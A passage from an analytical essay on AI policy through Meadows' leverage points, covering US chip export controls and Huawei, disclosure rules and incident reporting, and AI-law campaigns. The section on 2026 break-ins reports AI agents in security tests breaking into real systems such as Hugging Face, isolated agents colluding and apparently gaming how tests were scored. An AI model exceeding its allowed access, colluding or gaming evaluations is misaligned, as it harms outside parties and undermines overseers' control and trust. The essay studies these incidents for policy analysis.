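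After a summit with Xi Jinping that year, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has the same processing score as the H100 and almost seven times that of the H20. Under the new policy, which took effect in January 2026, officials review applications case by case, and the chips pass through the United States, which charges a 25% tariff on them. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

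The controls then tightened again. On May 31, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau in charge of the controls, issued guidance confirming that exporters still need a licence to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even if the chips are delivered outside China. Another rule on overseas access to advanced computing took effect on November 19, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

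Two days before that, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips to China, but didn't explain why. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them in the previous quarter, about 2% of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue.

By this time the Chinese government was also a large obstacle to sales. AsiaOne reports that around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese companies couldn't comply with both governments' conditions, because Beijing told them to limit their use of Nvidia chips to their overseas operations, while Washington required Chinese buyers to use the chips only in China.

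In the model of a stock of 200 units, factories that others built in response to a policy kept running after the policy ended. Similarly, China didn't go back to buying freely when the United States relaxed its rules. Repeated reversals in US policy probably made this more likely, because a Chinese company that builds its data centres around Nvidia's chips has to count on Washington still allowing sales in two years.

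### How a shortage pays for new factories

Export controls leave Chinese AI companies unable to buy enough foreign chips, so they order from Huawei. Huawei pays SMIC to make the processors, and both spend part of the income on engineers, factory space and machines from Chinese equipment makers. Their next chips are better and more plentiful, which brings in more orders. This is a reinforcing loop, and the controls strengthen it by sending Huawei customers who used to buy from Nvidia.

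The Chinese government increases the loop's gain by investing in chipmakers and steering buyers towards them. Semafor's *China tech companies tout AI chip advancements* (2025) reported that Huawei, long secretive about its chip business, announced its long-term plans a day after the government banned certain Nvidia chips in September 2025. At about the same time, Tencent said it had "fully adapted" its AI infrastructure to domestic hardware.

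Chip software also improves through a feedback loop. Nvidia's programming tools are good partly because demanding customers have spent years finding their faults. Epoch AI expects that Chinese AI companies could do the same for Huawei, because a chip shortage gives them a strong reason to get the most out of each chip. But it says that this loop is only beginning, that Huawei's software remains years behind, and that Chinese companies still choose Nvidia when they can get it.

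The speed of the chipmaking loop depends on its scarcest inputs, and the United States controls two of them, lithography machines and HBM. It therefore pushes the loop in both directions. Its limits on chip exports raise demand for Huawei's products, while its limits on equipment and memory restrict how many Huawei can supply. Both effects raise prices. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (September 2026) reported that Huawei had recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT chip by 60%, citing tight supplies of components.

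In Meadows' example of the drug trade, suppliers spent the profits from higher prices on planes and boats to evade the police. Huawei can also invest its extra profits, but the money doesn't help much if nobody will sell it chipmaking machines.

The two sets of controls also occupy different places on Meadows' list. Limits on chips are rules (number 5) whose reach depends on numbers (number 12), and Nvidia got around those numbers within about a month. Equipment controls are also rules, but they act on physical structure (number 10), where Meadows saw the leverage in the original design. China's chipmaking industry is still being built, and equipment controls slow that work. This also lowers the gain of the reinforcing loop (number 7), so equipment controls should be harder to get around than chip limits.

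### What Huawei can make

Huawei is the leading Chinese designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that Huawei would make 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, up from 800,000 in 2025. Measured by arithmetic speed, the 2026 chips would be equivalent to about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia would make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei would produce slightly under 4% as much compute.

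The estimate breaks down Huawei's output by memory source. The last column follows from Epoch AI's figures, since an Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H100 and the 910Cs make up the rest of the total.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 340,000 |
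| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

About 43% of the compute therefore depends on foreign memory that the controls are meant to block. The rest comes to 500,000 H100-equivalents, about 2% of Nvidia's output. Some of the processors are foreign too. In 2024 Huawei bought roughly $500 million of wafers from TSMC through a shell company, and a teardown of its 910C chip found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. Counting Huawei's chips therefore overstates what Chinese factories can make.

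SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia is moving to. Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to pass the equivalent of TSMC's 5-nanometre generation before 2030. TSMC was already making a 5-nanometre phone processor for Huawei in 2020, so the controls set Huawei back about a decade on this measure.

SMIC doesn't publish its yields, the share of chips on a wafer that work. As an illustration, Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for a small phone processor of 137 square millimetres. If defects are spread evenly, the yield is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the chip's area, so a 70% yield implies a D of about 0.0026. The same defect rate gives a yield of about 18% for a 665-square-millimetre die, the size of each of the two processors in the 910C, and about 35% at 400 square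 millimetres, the size in the Ascend 950. Shrinking the die would have roughly doubled the share of usable silicon, which is probably why Huawei did it, even though it gave up some speed per chip.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tightest limit on China's AI chip production for now. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the last months of 2024, before the controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's share to run out in 2026. The main Chinese supplier, CXMT, was starting only about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025. Analysts expect 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would produce about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year.

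Huawei is doing much better in its home market. In 2026, the Financial Times' *Huawei’s AI chip sales surge as Nvidia stalls in China* reported that Huawei was set to take the largest share of China's AI chip market that year, with sales up by at least 60%. An Associated Press report that June, published in Macau Daily Times as *Nvidia’s AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), also said local chipmakers were in the lead.

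But Huawei can't make enough chips. The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a single data centre, half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that supply couldn't keep up with demand.

### The case that the controls backfired

Nvidia is the best-known advocate of this view. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia's argument deserves an answer even though the company has an obvious interest. According to Fortune, its revenue forecast for a single quarter of 2025 would have been $8 billion higher without the restrictions.

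As long as Chinese companies build on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia earns money to spend on better chips, Chinese engineers get used to its software, and Washington can threaten to cut off supply. If the companies switch to Huawei, these advantages go to Huawei or disappear. The threat of a cut-off works only while China depends on the supply, so using it often enough makes it ineffective.

The market has moved in the direction Huang feared. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that in the year to April 2026, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. Huawei is also looking for customers in countries such as Malaysia and Egypt. If it succeeds, the United States could lose influence in places where its controls never restricted sales.

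US controls may also have given the Chinese government and Chinese industry a shared goal. Before 2019 the government wanted a domestic chip industry, but companies such as Huawei and Alibaba mostly wanted the best chips and bought them from TSMC and Nvidia. Few of them had a commercial reason to help SMIC through years of poor yields until the controls gave them one. Meadows' preferred cure for policy resistance was to find a larger goal that the actors share.

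### The case that they didn't

China was pursuing self-sufficiency in chips before the controls. In 2014 the government set up a national investment fund, which raised about 139 billion yuan, and in 2015 it published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan to make 70% of the country's core components at home by 2025. A second fund raised about 204 billion yuan in 2019, and a third about 344 billion in 2024. This growth fits the idea that the controls made Beijing try harder, but the funds were growing from the start, and nobody knows how large the third would have been without the controls.

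Like Epoch AI, the Institute for Progress estimates that Huawei's output is small beside American production. It expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, about 1% to 2% of the 6.89 million it expects from the United States. David Feith cites these figures in a 2026 piece for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank that favours a hard line on China. Epoch AI expects the gap between Nvidia's best chips and Huawei's to grow from about 7 times to about 17.5 times by 2027.

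Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described their limited access to chips. Developers' behaviour also suggests a shortage. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's. The Straits Times reported that, as of September 2026, leading Chinese developers still trained their models largely on Nvidia's chips and used Chinese ones mostly to run the finished models.

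These are good answers to the claim that the controls have already backfired, but weaker answers to the claim that they will backfire in the long run, which is when Forrester would have expected trouble. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of Epoch's estimate for Nvidia in 2028, but 14 to 20 times Huawei's output in 2026.

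It also matters whether the aim is to keep a lead or to deny China a capability. An H100 running for a year at a third of its rated speed performs about 2 × 10^22 operations, so training a model with 10^26 operations takes around 5,000 of them for a year. In theory, Huawei's 2026 output could train about 180 such models a year if the chips did nothing else. Huawei's chips are hard to train on and companies need most of them to serve customers, but the Chinese military wouldn't need 180 models. A share of 4% is reassuring about the commercial race, but much less so about the military aim the US government gave for the controls in 2023.

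### What company results can't settle

Revenue figures are weak evidence that the loop is at work. The most striking is for Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, whose revenue rose by 4,300%, according to Fortune. But a company can grow that fast only from a very small base, and Chinese demand for AI chips would have soared after ChatGPT's release in 2022 regardless of US policy.

Economists usually estimate the effect of a policy such as export controls by comparing companies it affected with similar companies it didn't, before and after it began. This method is called difference-in-differences. If the number of patents grew by 30% at Chinese companies that lost access to American suppliers and by 20% at similar companies that didn't, economists using this method would attribute the extra 10 percentage points to the controls.

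Comparing restricted Chinese companies with unrestricted ones is a poor way to measure how export controls affect research, for three reasons. First, Beijing tends to subsidise the same companies that Washington restricts, so any extra research they do could be due to either government. Second, the controls may also affect unrestricted companies, which may prepare to be restricted next or pick up orders that a restricted rival can't fill. Third, if the controls made both groups do more research, the comparison would miss the increase they had in common.

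Third, patents and revenue don't measure chip output. A company can file more patents because it has to redo work that a foreign supplier used to do. If Huawei sold the same number of 950DTs after its price rise, its revenue from them would go up by 60%, but it would be supplying no more compute. A careful study could show that the controls changed what Chinese companies do, which is the first condition for policy resistance. Showing that this change offset the controls would also require an estimate of how many working chips the extra effort produced.

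### Getting compute without making it

Chinese buyers have also maintained their compute by stockpiling, smuggling and renting foreign chips. The memory stockpile is the clearest reaction to the controls themselves, because companies expected them and stocked up in the months before they took effect.

Smuggling is harder to measure because much of it goes undetected. Epoch AI counted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted and missing chips in indictments and investigative reporting through the end of 2025. It estimates the true total at 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At 660,000, smuggled chips would make up about a third of the compute in China.

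Chinese companies can also rent time on chips in other countries, which lets them use the compute without bringing the chips to China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, counting rented capacity along with domestic, legally imported and smuggled chips. A companion piece based its estimate on what Chinese users seem to need and got nearly the same total. Its author said that the method involved a lot of guessing and that both figures could be wrong and agree only by coincidence.

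People describe China's position very differently depending on what they measure. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI compute at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time. That figure leaves out smuggled and rented chips. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's access was higher, at about an eighth of the world's total, mostly because it counted those chips too. China's share of the world's compute fell even as its self-sufficiency rose because the rest of the world, especially the big American cloud companies, bought chips much faster.

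China's own import restrictions now reduce its compute. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have about two thirds of the combined arithmetic speed of Huawei's 2026 output, and they are easier to use than Huawei's chips. By leaving them there, Beijing gives up compute now in the hope of a stronger domestic chip industry. In the short run, this adds to the reduction caused by American export controls, although the American policymakers who approved the H200 sales no longer wanted that reduction.

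### Getting more from the same compute

A company can also make up for missing chips by getting the same result with less compute. One way is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which found that the practice had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industry. In one 2024 project, researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Chinese model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of a single expensive query.

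A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation is also common outside China, and a model trained this way still needs chips for training and use.

Chinese developers have also worked around the controls through efficient engineering. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. Its engineers programmed part of each chip to handle communication and make up for the H800's slowed link, plainly in response to the controls. In July 2026, DW reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, rivalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on key benchmarks and matched or beat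 it in some tests with far less computing power.

American developers can buy all the Nvidia chips they can afford and still work hard on efficiency, so it would be a mistake to credit the controls with all of Chinese developers' gains. Judging the controls' effect would require knowing whether Chinese developers improved faster than they would have with more chips, and benchmark scores can't show that.

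These reactions add no chips, so estimates of China's compute don't include them. If the controls are meant to limit what Chinese AI can do, these reactions may offset them more than anything else does.

### Hitting back at the policy

China has also used its own export restrictions to put pressure on the US controls. In August 2023 it began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States, a day after Washington announced its limits on HBM. In October 2025 it announced much wider licensing of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets in products ranging from cars to chipmaking machines. Within weeks the two governments reached a truce. China suspended the new rare-earth rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its restrictions to subsidiaries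 of the Chinese companies on its lists.

In Meadows' example of policy resistance, drug dealers could evade the police but couldn't make them withdraw. A government that controls something the other side needs can do both. China limited its mineral exports, and the American government agreed to suspend one of its export control rules in response. China undid part of the policy this way without making any chips, though it lost some exports.

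### Estimating the offset

Stockpiling, smuggling and the shell company that bought from TSMC all meet the first condition for policy resistance, because nobody would have needed them without the controls. Domestic chipmaking meets it in part, since the controls added to an effort that had already begun. Distillation and work on efficiency meet it least clearly.

The second condition requires an estimate of the compute China would have had without the controls. Nvidia's sales give a starting point. In late 2023 the company stated that China and the other countries affected by the new licence rules had been providing 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. That share may be too high for later years, because some of those sales came from buyers rushing to beat the next restriction, and because American spending on data centres has grown sharply since. A range of 10% to 25% of the world's compute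 seems reasonable for China.

At the end of 2025, the world had AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million from legal imports and domestic production, and ChinaTalk puts China's total at 2.8 million. As a first calculation, I assume that China would have had 1.2 million under the controls if nobody had smuggled or rented chips, and that the other 1.6 million came from the reaction to the controls.

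| China's share of world compute without controls | Stock without controls | Direct effect of the controls | Offset from smuggling and renting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 million | 0.8 million | 200% |
| 15% | 3 million | 1.8 million | 89% |
| 20% | 4 million | 2.8 million | 57% |
| 25% | 5 million | 3.8 million | 42% |

The controls have increased China's total compute only if China would have had less than 2.8 million, or 14% of the world's stock, without them. Some Chinese companies would have rented foreign compute even without controls, so the calculation overstates the offset by counting all of that compute as a reaction. It also understates the offset by leaving out the part of Huawei's production that is a reaction. If half of the 1.2 million came from Chinese chipmakers and none of that half would have existed without the controls, the offset in the 20% row would rise from 57%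 to 65%.

The uncertainty in ChinaTalk's total matters much more. With the share fixed at 20%, a total of 1.8 million gives an offset of 21%, and a total of 4.8 million gives 129%. So the data can't rule out a small offset or a backfire, and any single figure is a guess. The most likely values and the complaints of Chinese developers fit a middling offset, in which the controls deprive China of a good deal of compute, but perhaps only half as much as they would have with no reaction.

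The offset will also probably change over time. In the 200-unit model, it started at zero and grew as others built capacity. China's actual offset started above zero because the stockpile was ready before the memory controls began, and that part of the offset is about to disappear. Epoch AI expects Chinese factories to close much of the gap in memory between 2026 and 2028 but not to come close to Nvidia's output before 2030. The offset could therefore fall for a few years after 2026 and then rise again. Smuggling, renting, or another deal that puts Nvidia's chips back on sale could change that path.

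## Disclosure rules and incident reports

A disclosure rule lets companies build what they like as long as they report it. Meadows ranked information flows 6th, above numbers, physical structure and both kinds of feedback loop, and she supported that ranking mainly with two stories. In one, households that could see their electricity meter used about 30% less power. In the other, American factories cut their toxic emissions by 40% after they had to report them. Researchers have since studied both subjects with much better data than she had.

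### The meter in the front hall

In *Thinking in Systems*, Meadows set the first story near Amsterdam during the oil crisis of the early 1970s. The meters had a small metal wheel that turned faster as a household used more electricity. In this version, electricity use differed by a third between similar families who paid the same price. Meadows wrote in an endnote that she heard the story at a conference in Kollekolle, Denmark, in 1973. She cited no data and didn't report the number of houses. Nobody had assigned families to houses at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

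Trials of energy feedback find much smaller savings. *Information Strategies and Energy Conservation Behavior* (Delmas, Fischlein and Asensio, 2013) pooled 156 field trials with about 525,000 participants and found an average saving of 7.4%. In the best trials, which had a control group and allowed for weather and household make-up, the saving was 2%. *Incentivising households to reduce electricity consumption* (Buckley) also found that newer and better studies report smaller effects. The largest set of experiments, reported in *Social norms and energy conservation* (Allcott, 2011), covered 600,000 American households, some of which received letters comparing their electricity use with their neighbours'. The letters cut consumption by 2.0%, one fifteenth of what Meadows reported for the hall meter.

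Smart meters provide a rough test of whether a meter's position matters. Waag, a Dutch research organisation, reported that Dutch households with smart meters saved less than 1%, against an expected 3.5%. Their meters sit out of sight in a cupboard, and customers have to pay extra for a display. In Great Britain, where installers offer a display at no extra cost, the Behavioural Insights Team estimated an electricity saving of 3.43% (Jones, 2023, *Smart meters deliver larger savings than expected in GB*). The comparison is crude because the two countries differ in many ways, but it fits Meadows' claim that visible information works better. The difference in savings is about 2.5 percentage points, less than a tenth of the gap Meadows described.

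One British trial seems to contradict even this, but it is weaker evidence against smart meters than it sounds. J-PAL's *Smart Meters*, a summary from a network of researchers who run randomised trials, describes how British Gas sent letters to 39,133 customers and offered some of them money to install a smart meter with a display. More of them installed one, but they used no less energy than customers who got no such offer. The £10 offer raised installations from 14.1% to about 18.6% of households. If every extra meter had cut its household's use by 3%, the group's average use would have fallen by only about 0.13%, which would be very hard to detect.

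The savings can also fade. *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions* (Allcott and Rogers, 2012) found that households cut their use within days of each of the first few reports, then quickly drifted back. *Home energy monitors may not cut electricity use* (Edwards, 2010) described a 15-month Dutch study of home monitors in which savings didn't last either. Information can even backfire for some people. Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2018) described their earlier experiment, in which households that used little electricity used more once they learned the average.

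Still, Allcott's result gives some support to Meadows' order. An electricity company would have to raise its price by 11% to 20% to get the same 2% saving in the short run, so a cheap letter (an information flow) matched the effect of a fairly large change in a number. But a government that wants a bigger saving can raise the price further, and sending more letters is unlikely to have the same effect.

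### What happened to the factories

The rule in Meadows' second story created the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a public database in which American manufacturers report how much of each chemical their factories release into the environment. She wrote that emissions had fallen 40% by 1990. Graham and Miller (2001), in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*, report a slower decline of 37% from 1988 to 1993 and 46% by 1999. Releases into the air fell faster than the total, by an average of 8% a year, but that would still be a drop of only about 15% between 1988 and 1990. Meadows may have counted from 1987, the first year of reporting, whose data are widely considered unreliable. Her figure was about right for the 1990s as a whole, but she dated it several years too early.

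Some of the decline happened only on paper. Graham and Miller cite a study that attributed half of the reductions in the waste factories reported between 1991 and 1994 to changes in reporting. For example, a factory might count an activity as recycling one year and as part of its production process the next, so that it no longer had to report it. Factories also stop reporting a chemical when they use less than a threshold amount. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that this could explain up to 40% of the decline in Massachusetts. If the same were true of the whole country, the 46% fall could be as small as about 28%.

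Some of the errors make companies look worse than they are. When the paper industry adopted a new way of estimating its methanol emissions in 1994, some mills' reported figures rose tenfold. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found that alarming emissions around Portland in the government's data weren't real. Accuracy may also have improved with time. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) reached that conclusion for lead after examining the figures reported around a 2001 change in the reporting rules.

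*Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005) gives the most careful answer to whether disclosure caused the real part of the decline, though only for oil refineries. Refineries became much cleaner after 1987, and not by switching to unlisted chemicals, but their toxic emissions fell mostly as a by-product of ordinary regulation of other pollutants. They were also cleaner in states that had set their own targets for reducing toxic releases. Earlier studies had found that companies' share prices dropped when the data came out. Bui pointed out that these studies had not allowed for all the companies' data coming out on the same day, and after correcting for this found no significant drop among oil companies. Bui concluded that disclosure probably worked mainly by helping state governments to regulate.

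Something similar happened in Washington. In 1985 Representative Henry Waxman estimated that industry released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and companies called the figure paranoid. The first reports totaled 2.7 billion pounds, more than thirty times as much. Graham and Miller credit this shock with helping to pass the stricter Clean Air Act of 1990. An information flow (number 6) helped produce a rule (number 5) that then cut emissions, so it is hard to credit the cuts to either one alone.

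The form of the information mattered as well. Journalists and campaigners turned the data into lists of the worst polluters, and executives who acted on them wanted above all to be off the list the next year, so they preferred quick fixes, such as new cleaning procedures, to slower changes in their products. The lists ranked companies by weight and not by danger, so they gave companies no reason to start with the most harmful chemicals. In 1998 the advocacy group Environmental Defense put the same data on a website where people could look up nearby polluters by zip code. The president of the chemical industry's trade association almost immediately warned its members that they would have to make further cuts. The website contained hardly any new facts about the companies, but it let many more people find and understand the existing ones.

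### What AI developers have to report

AI disclosure rules differ in how much of the disclosed information reaches the public. The table covers the main rules for developers of the most advanced models.

| Rule | What the public sees | What officials receive | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety frameworks, and a report with each new frontier model | Incident reports, and regular summaries of risks from models used inside the company, sent to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
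| EU code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025 | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, where these help to reduce systemic risk | Full frameworks, model reports and incident reports, sent to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Safety protocols | Incident reports, sent to the state | 72 hours |

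SB 53 applies only to models above its compute threshold, and most of its requirements apply to large developers. When these developers release a frontier model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much they used outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security if published. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including for a false statement about catastrophic risk.

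The EU code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way to show compliance with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Providers must publish a summary of the content they used for training whether or not they sign.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature amended it in 2026. The act gives developers three days to report a safety incident, compared with California's fifteen.

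California defines a reportable incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and loss of control over a model count only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary that doesn't identify companies.

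Factories report under their own names and in a standard format, so anyone can compare them, but nobody will be able to list the worst AI developers from California's summaries. The incident reports may be useful to the officials who read them, but they won't put public pressure on any particular company.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, created by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores named AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about the data, labour and compute behind a model, the model itself, and how people use it. A foundation model is a large model, such as those behind chatbots, that developers can adapt to many tasks.

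| Edition | Companies scored | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 |

The rise in 2024 looks like a success for disclosure. The researchers asked companies to report on themselves, and on average each one revealed previously unpublished information on about 17 of the 100 questions.

The fall in 2025 is partly due to a change in which companies were scored. The 2024 edition scored only companies that had agreed to submit a report, which were probably the more open ones. In 2025 the researchers also scored companies that didn't cooperate, using whatever information they could find. The five companies and projects that left the index had averaged 63 in 2024, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from 55 to 49,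 so lower scores among these companies account for only about a third of the 18-point fall.

Even that third is hard to interpret, because the researchers rewrote many of the questions and added harder ones on how companies acquire data and monitor their models. A company could therefore lose points without becoming more secretive. Some of the drops are probably too large to explain this way. Meta fell from 60 to 31, OpenAI from 49 to 35, and the French developer Mistral from 55 to 18, but IBM rose from 64 to 95 under the same new questions.

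*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that the largest American developers ranked in the middle. It suggests that they want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but gain nothing from a very high one. They are in much the same position as the factory executives who wanted only to get off the list of top polluters. Such a ranking acts as a balancing loop in which companies try not to stand out, so it probably does more to improve the worst companies than the average ones.

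### The break-ins of 2026

A series of incidents in 2026 tested whether information about AI systems changes what companies do. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI disclosed the break-in and called it a "warning shot". In August, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

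Other developers then reported incidents. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real, and found no sign that they had tried to hide what they did. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar case, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google had too.

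The sequence suggests that the first disclosure prompted the others. Once one company had admitted a break-in, its competitors had good reason to check their own records, and admitting the same thing was less embarrassing than going first. Alternatively, they may all have been running similar tests with similarly capable models and discovered the problem at about the same time. British government testers reported another Claude incident that is not among Anthropic's four cases, so some of the information came from outside the companies.

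Existing law probably had little to do with this. Nobody was reported hurt, and it is debatable whether the Hugging Face break-in met California's definition of a reportable incident. The European code fits the case better because it asks for a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach that a model helped cause, but that report goes to the AI Office, not the public. Most of what the public learned in those months came from companies that chose to publish, from METR and from journalists.

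This information did reach people who could act on it. The Los Angeles Times reported in November that California had sued OpenAI on the 16th, four months after the break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. As with the factories, the clearest reaction so far has come from a government that could enforce rules, and any change in behaviour the court orders will result from a rule as much as from the disclosure.

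It is harder to tell whether companies now run their tests more safely. The number of reported break-ins could fall because companies are running fewer tests or reporting fewer incidents. If a company had four break-ins in 1,000 tests one year and two in 200 the next, its count would have halved while its rate rose from 0.4% to 1%. A useful reporting rule would therefore require companies to disclose the number of tests as well as the number of incidents.

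### How companies might react

The factories give the best evidence that companies can comply with a disclosure rule without reducing the harm it covers. When companies reclassified their waste, their figures improved but the pollution stayed the same. AI developers could do something similar, because SB 53 lets each company write its own framework and choose which tests to summarise. Two companies could publish documents of equal length after very different amounts of work. The law has been in force for less than a year, and finding out whether this is happening would require an outside check of the documents against the companies' practice.

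A second possible reaction is to test less. All the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took place during tests, so a developer that ran no security tests would have had nothing to disclose. The closest parallel is Bennear's finding about factories that dropped below the reporting threshold, although some of them may really have used less of the chemical. There is no public evidence that AI developers have reacted this way, and there is reason to doubt that the reaction would be large, because developers also test models to find out what they can sell, and a company that stopped testing would learn about its models' faults from its customers.

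Fear of lawsuits could also keep companies silent. The transparency index provides some indirect evidence, since training data is among the subjects companies are least open about, and copyright holders have sued them over it. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case that authors brought over pirated copies of their books. But competition would also explain the silence. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld details of the model's data and size, citing competition and safety.

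California's suit against OpenAI will be a better test of whether lawsuits discourage disclosure. Anthropic, Meta and Google all made their disclosures before the suit, so those can't show its effect. If companies that run similar tests publish noticeably less about them in 2027, and outside testers keep finding incidents that the companies didn't mention, that would be good evidence that lawsuits had discouraged disclosure. It would meet the first condition for policy resistance, that the policy changed behaviour. Estimating the offset would also require knowing how many incidents the companies had left out.

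Aviation has a partial remedy for underreporting. American pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. AI companies might admit more under a similar arrangement, but they would also feel less public pressure, because nobody could use the anonymous reports to list companies by name.

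How an incident should be reported depends on who the information is for. Meadows wrote that systems work well when the right feedback gets to the right place at the right time. If a test was badly isolated, a detailed account within days would help the teams that set up such tests at every company, even if it were anonymous. California's yearly summary is too slow and too general for this. If a company knows about a danger and accepts it, the information should go to those with power over it, such as a regulator, a court or its customers, and they need to know the company's name.

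## AI laws and the campaigns against them

Meadows ranked rules 5th, one place above information flows. She ranked the power to change a system's own structure, including its rules, 4th, and predicted that the higher a change ranks, the more people resist it. The AI laws of 2024 to 2026 allow a rough test of that prediction, because lawmakers proposed numbers, reporting duties and prohibitions in the same bills, and lobbying reports and election filings partly record how the companies responded.

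### Two bills in California and one in New York

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which aimed to make the developers of the largest AI models responsible for preventing catastrophes. By August the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to publish a safety plan, be able to shut the model down completely and hire an independent auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties.

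Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047. Anthropic criticised an early version, then wrote after amendments that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, so it would cover large models doing routine work but miss small ones used in dangerous settings.

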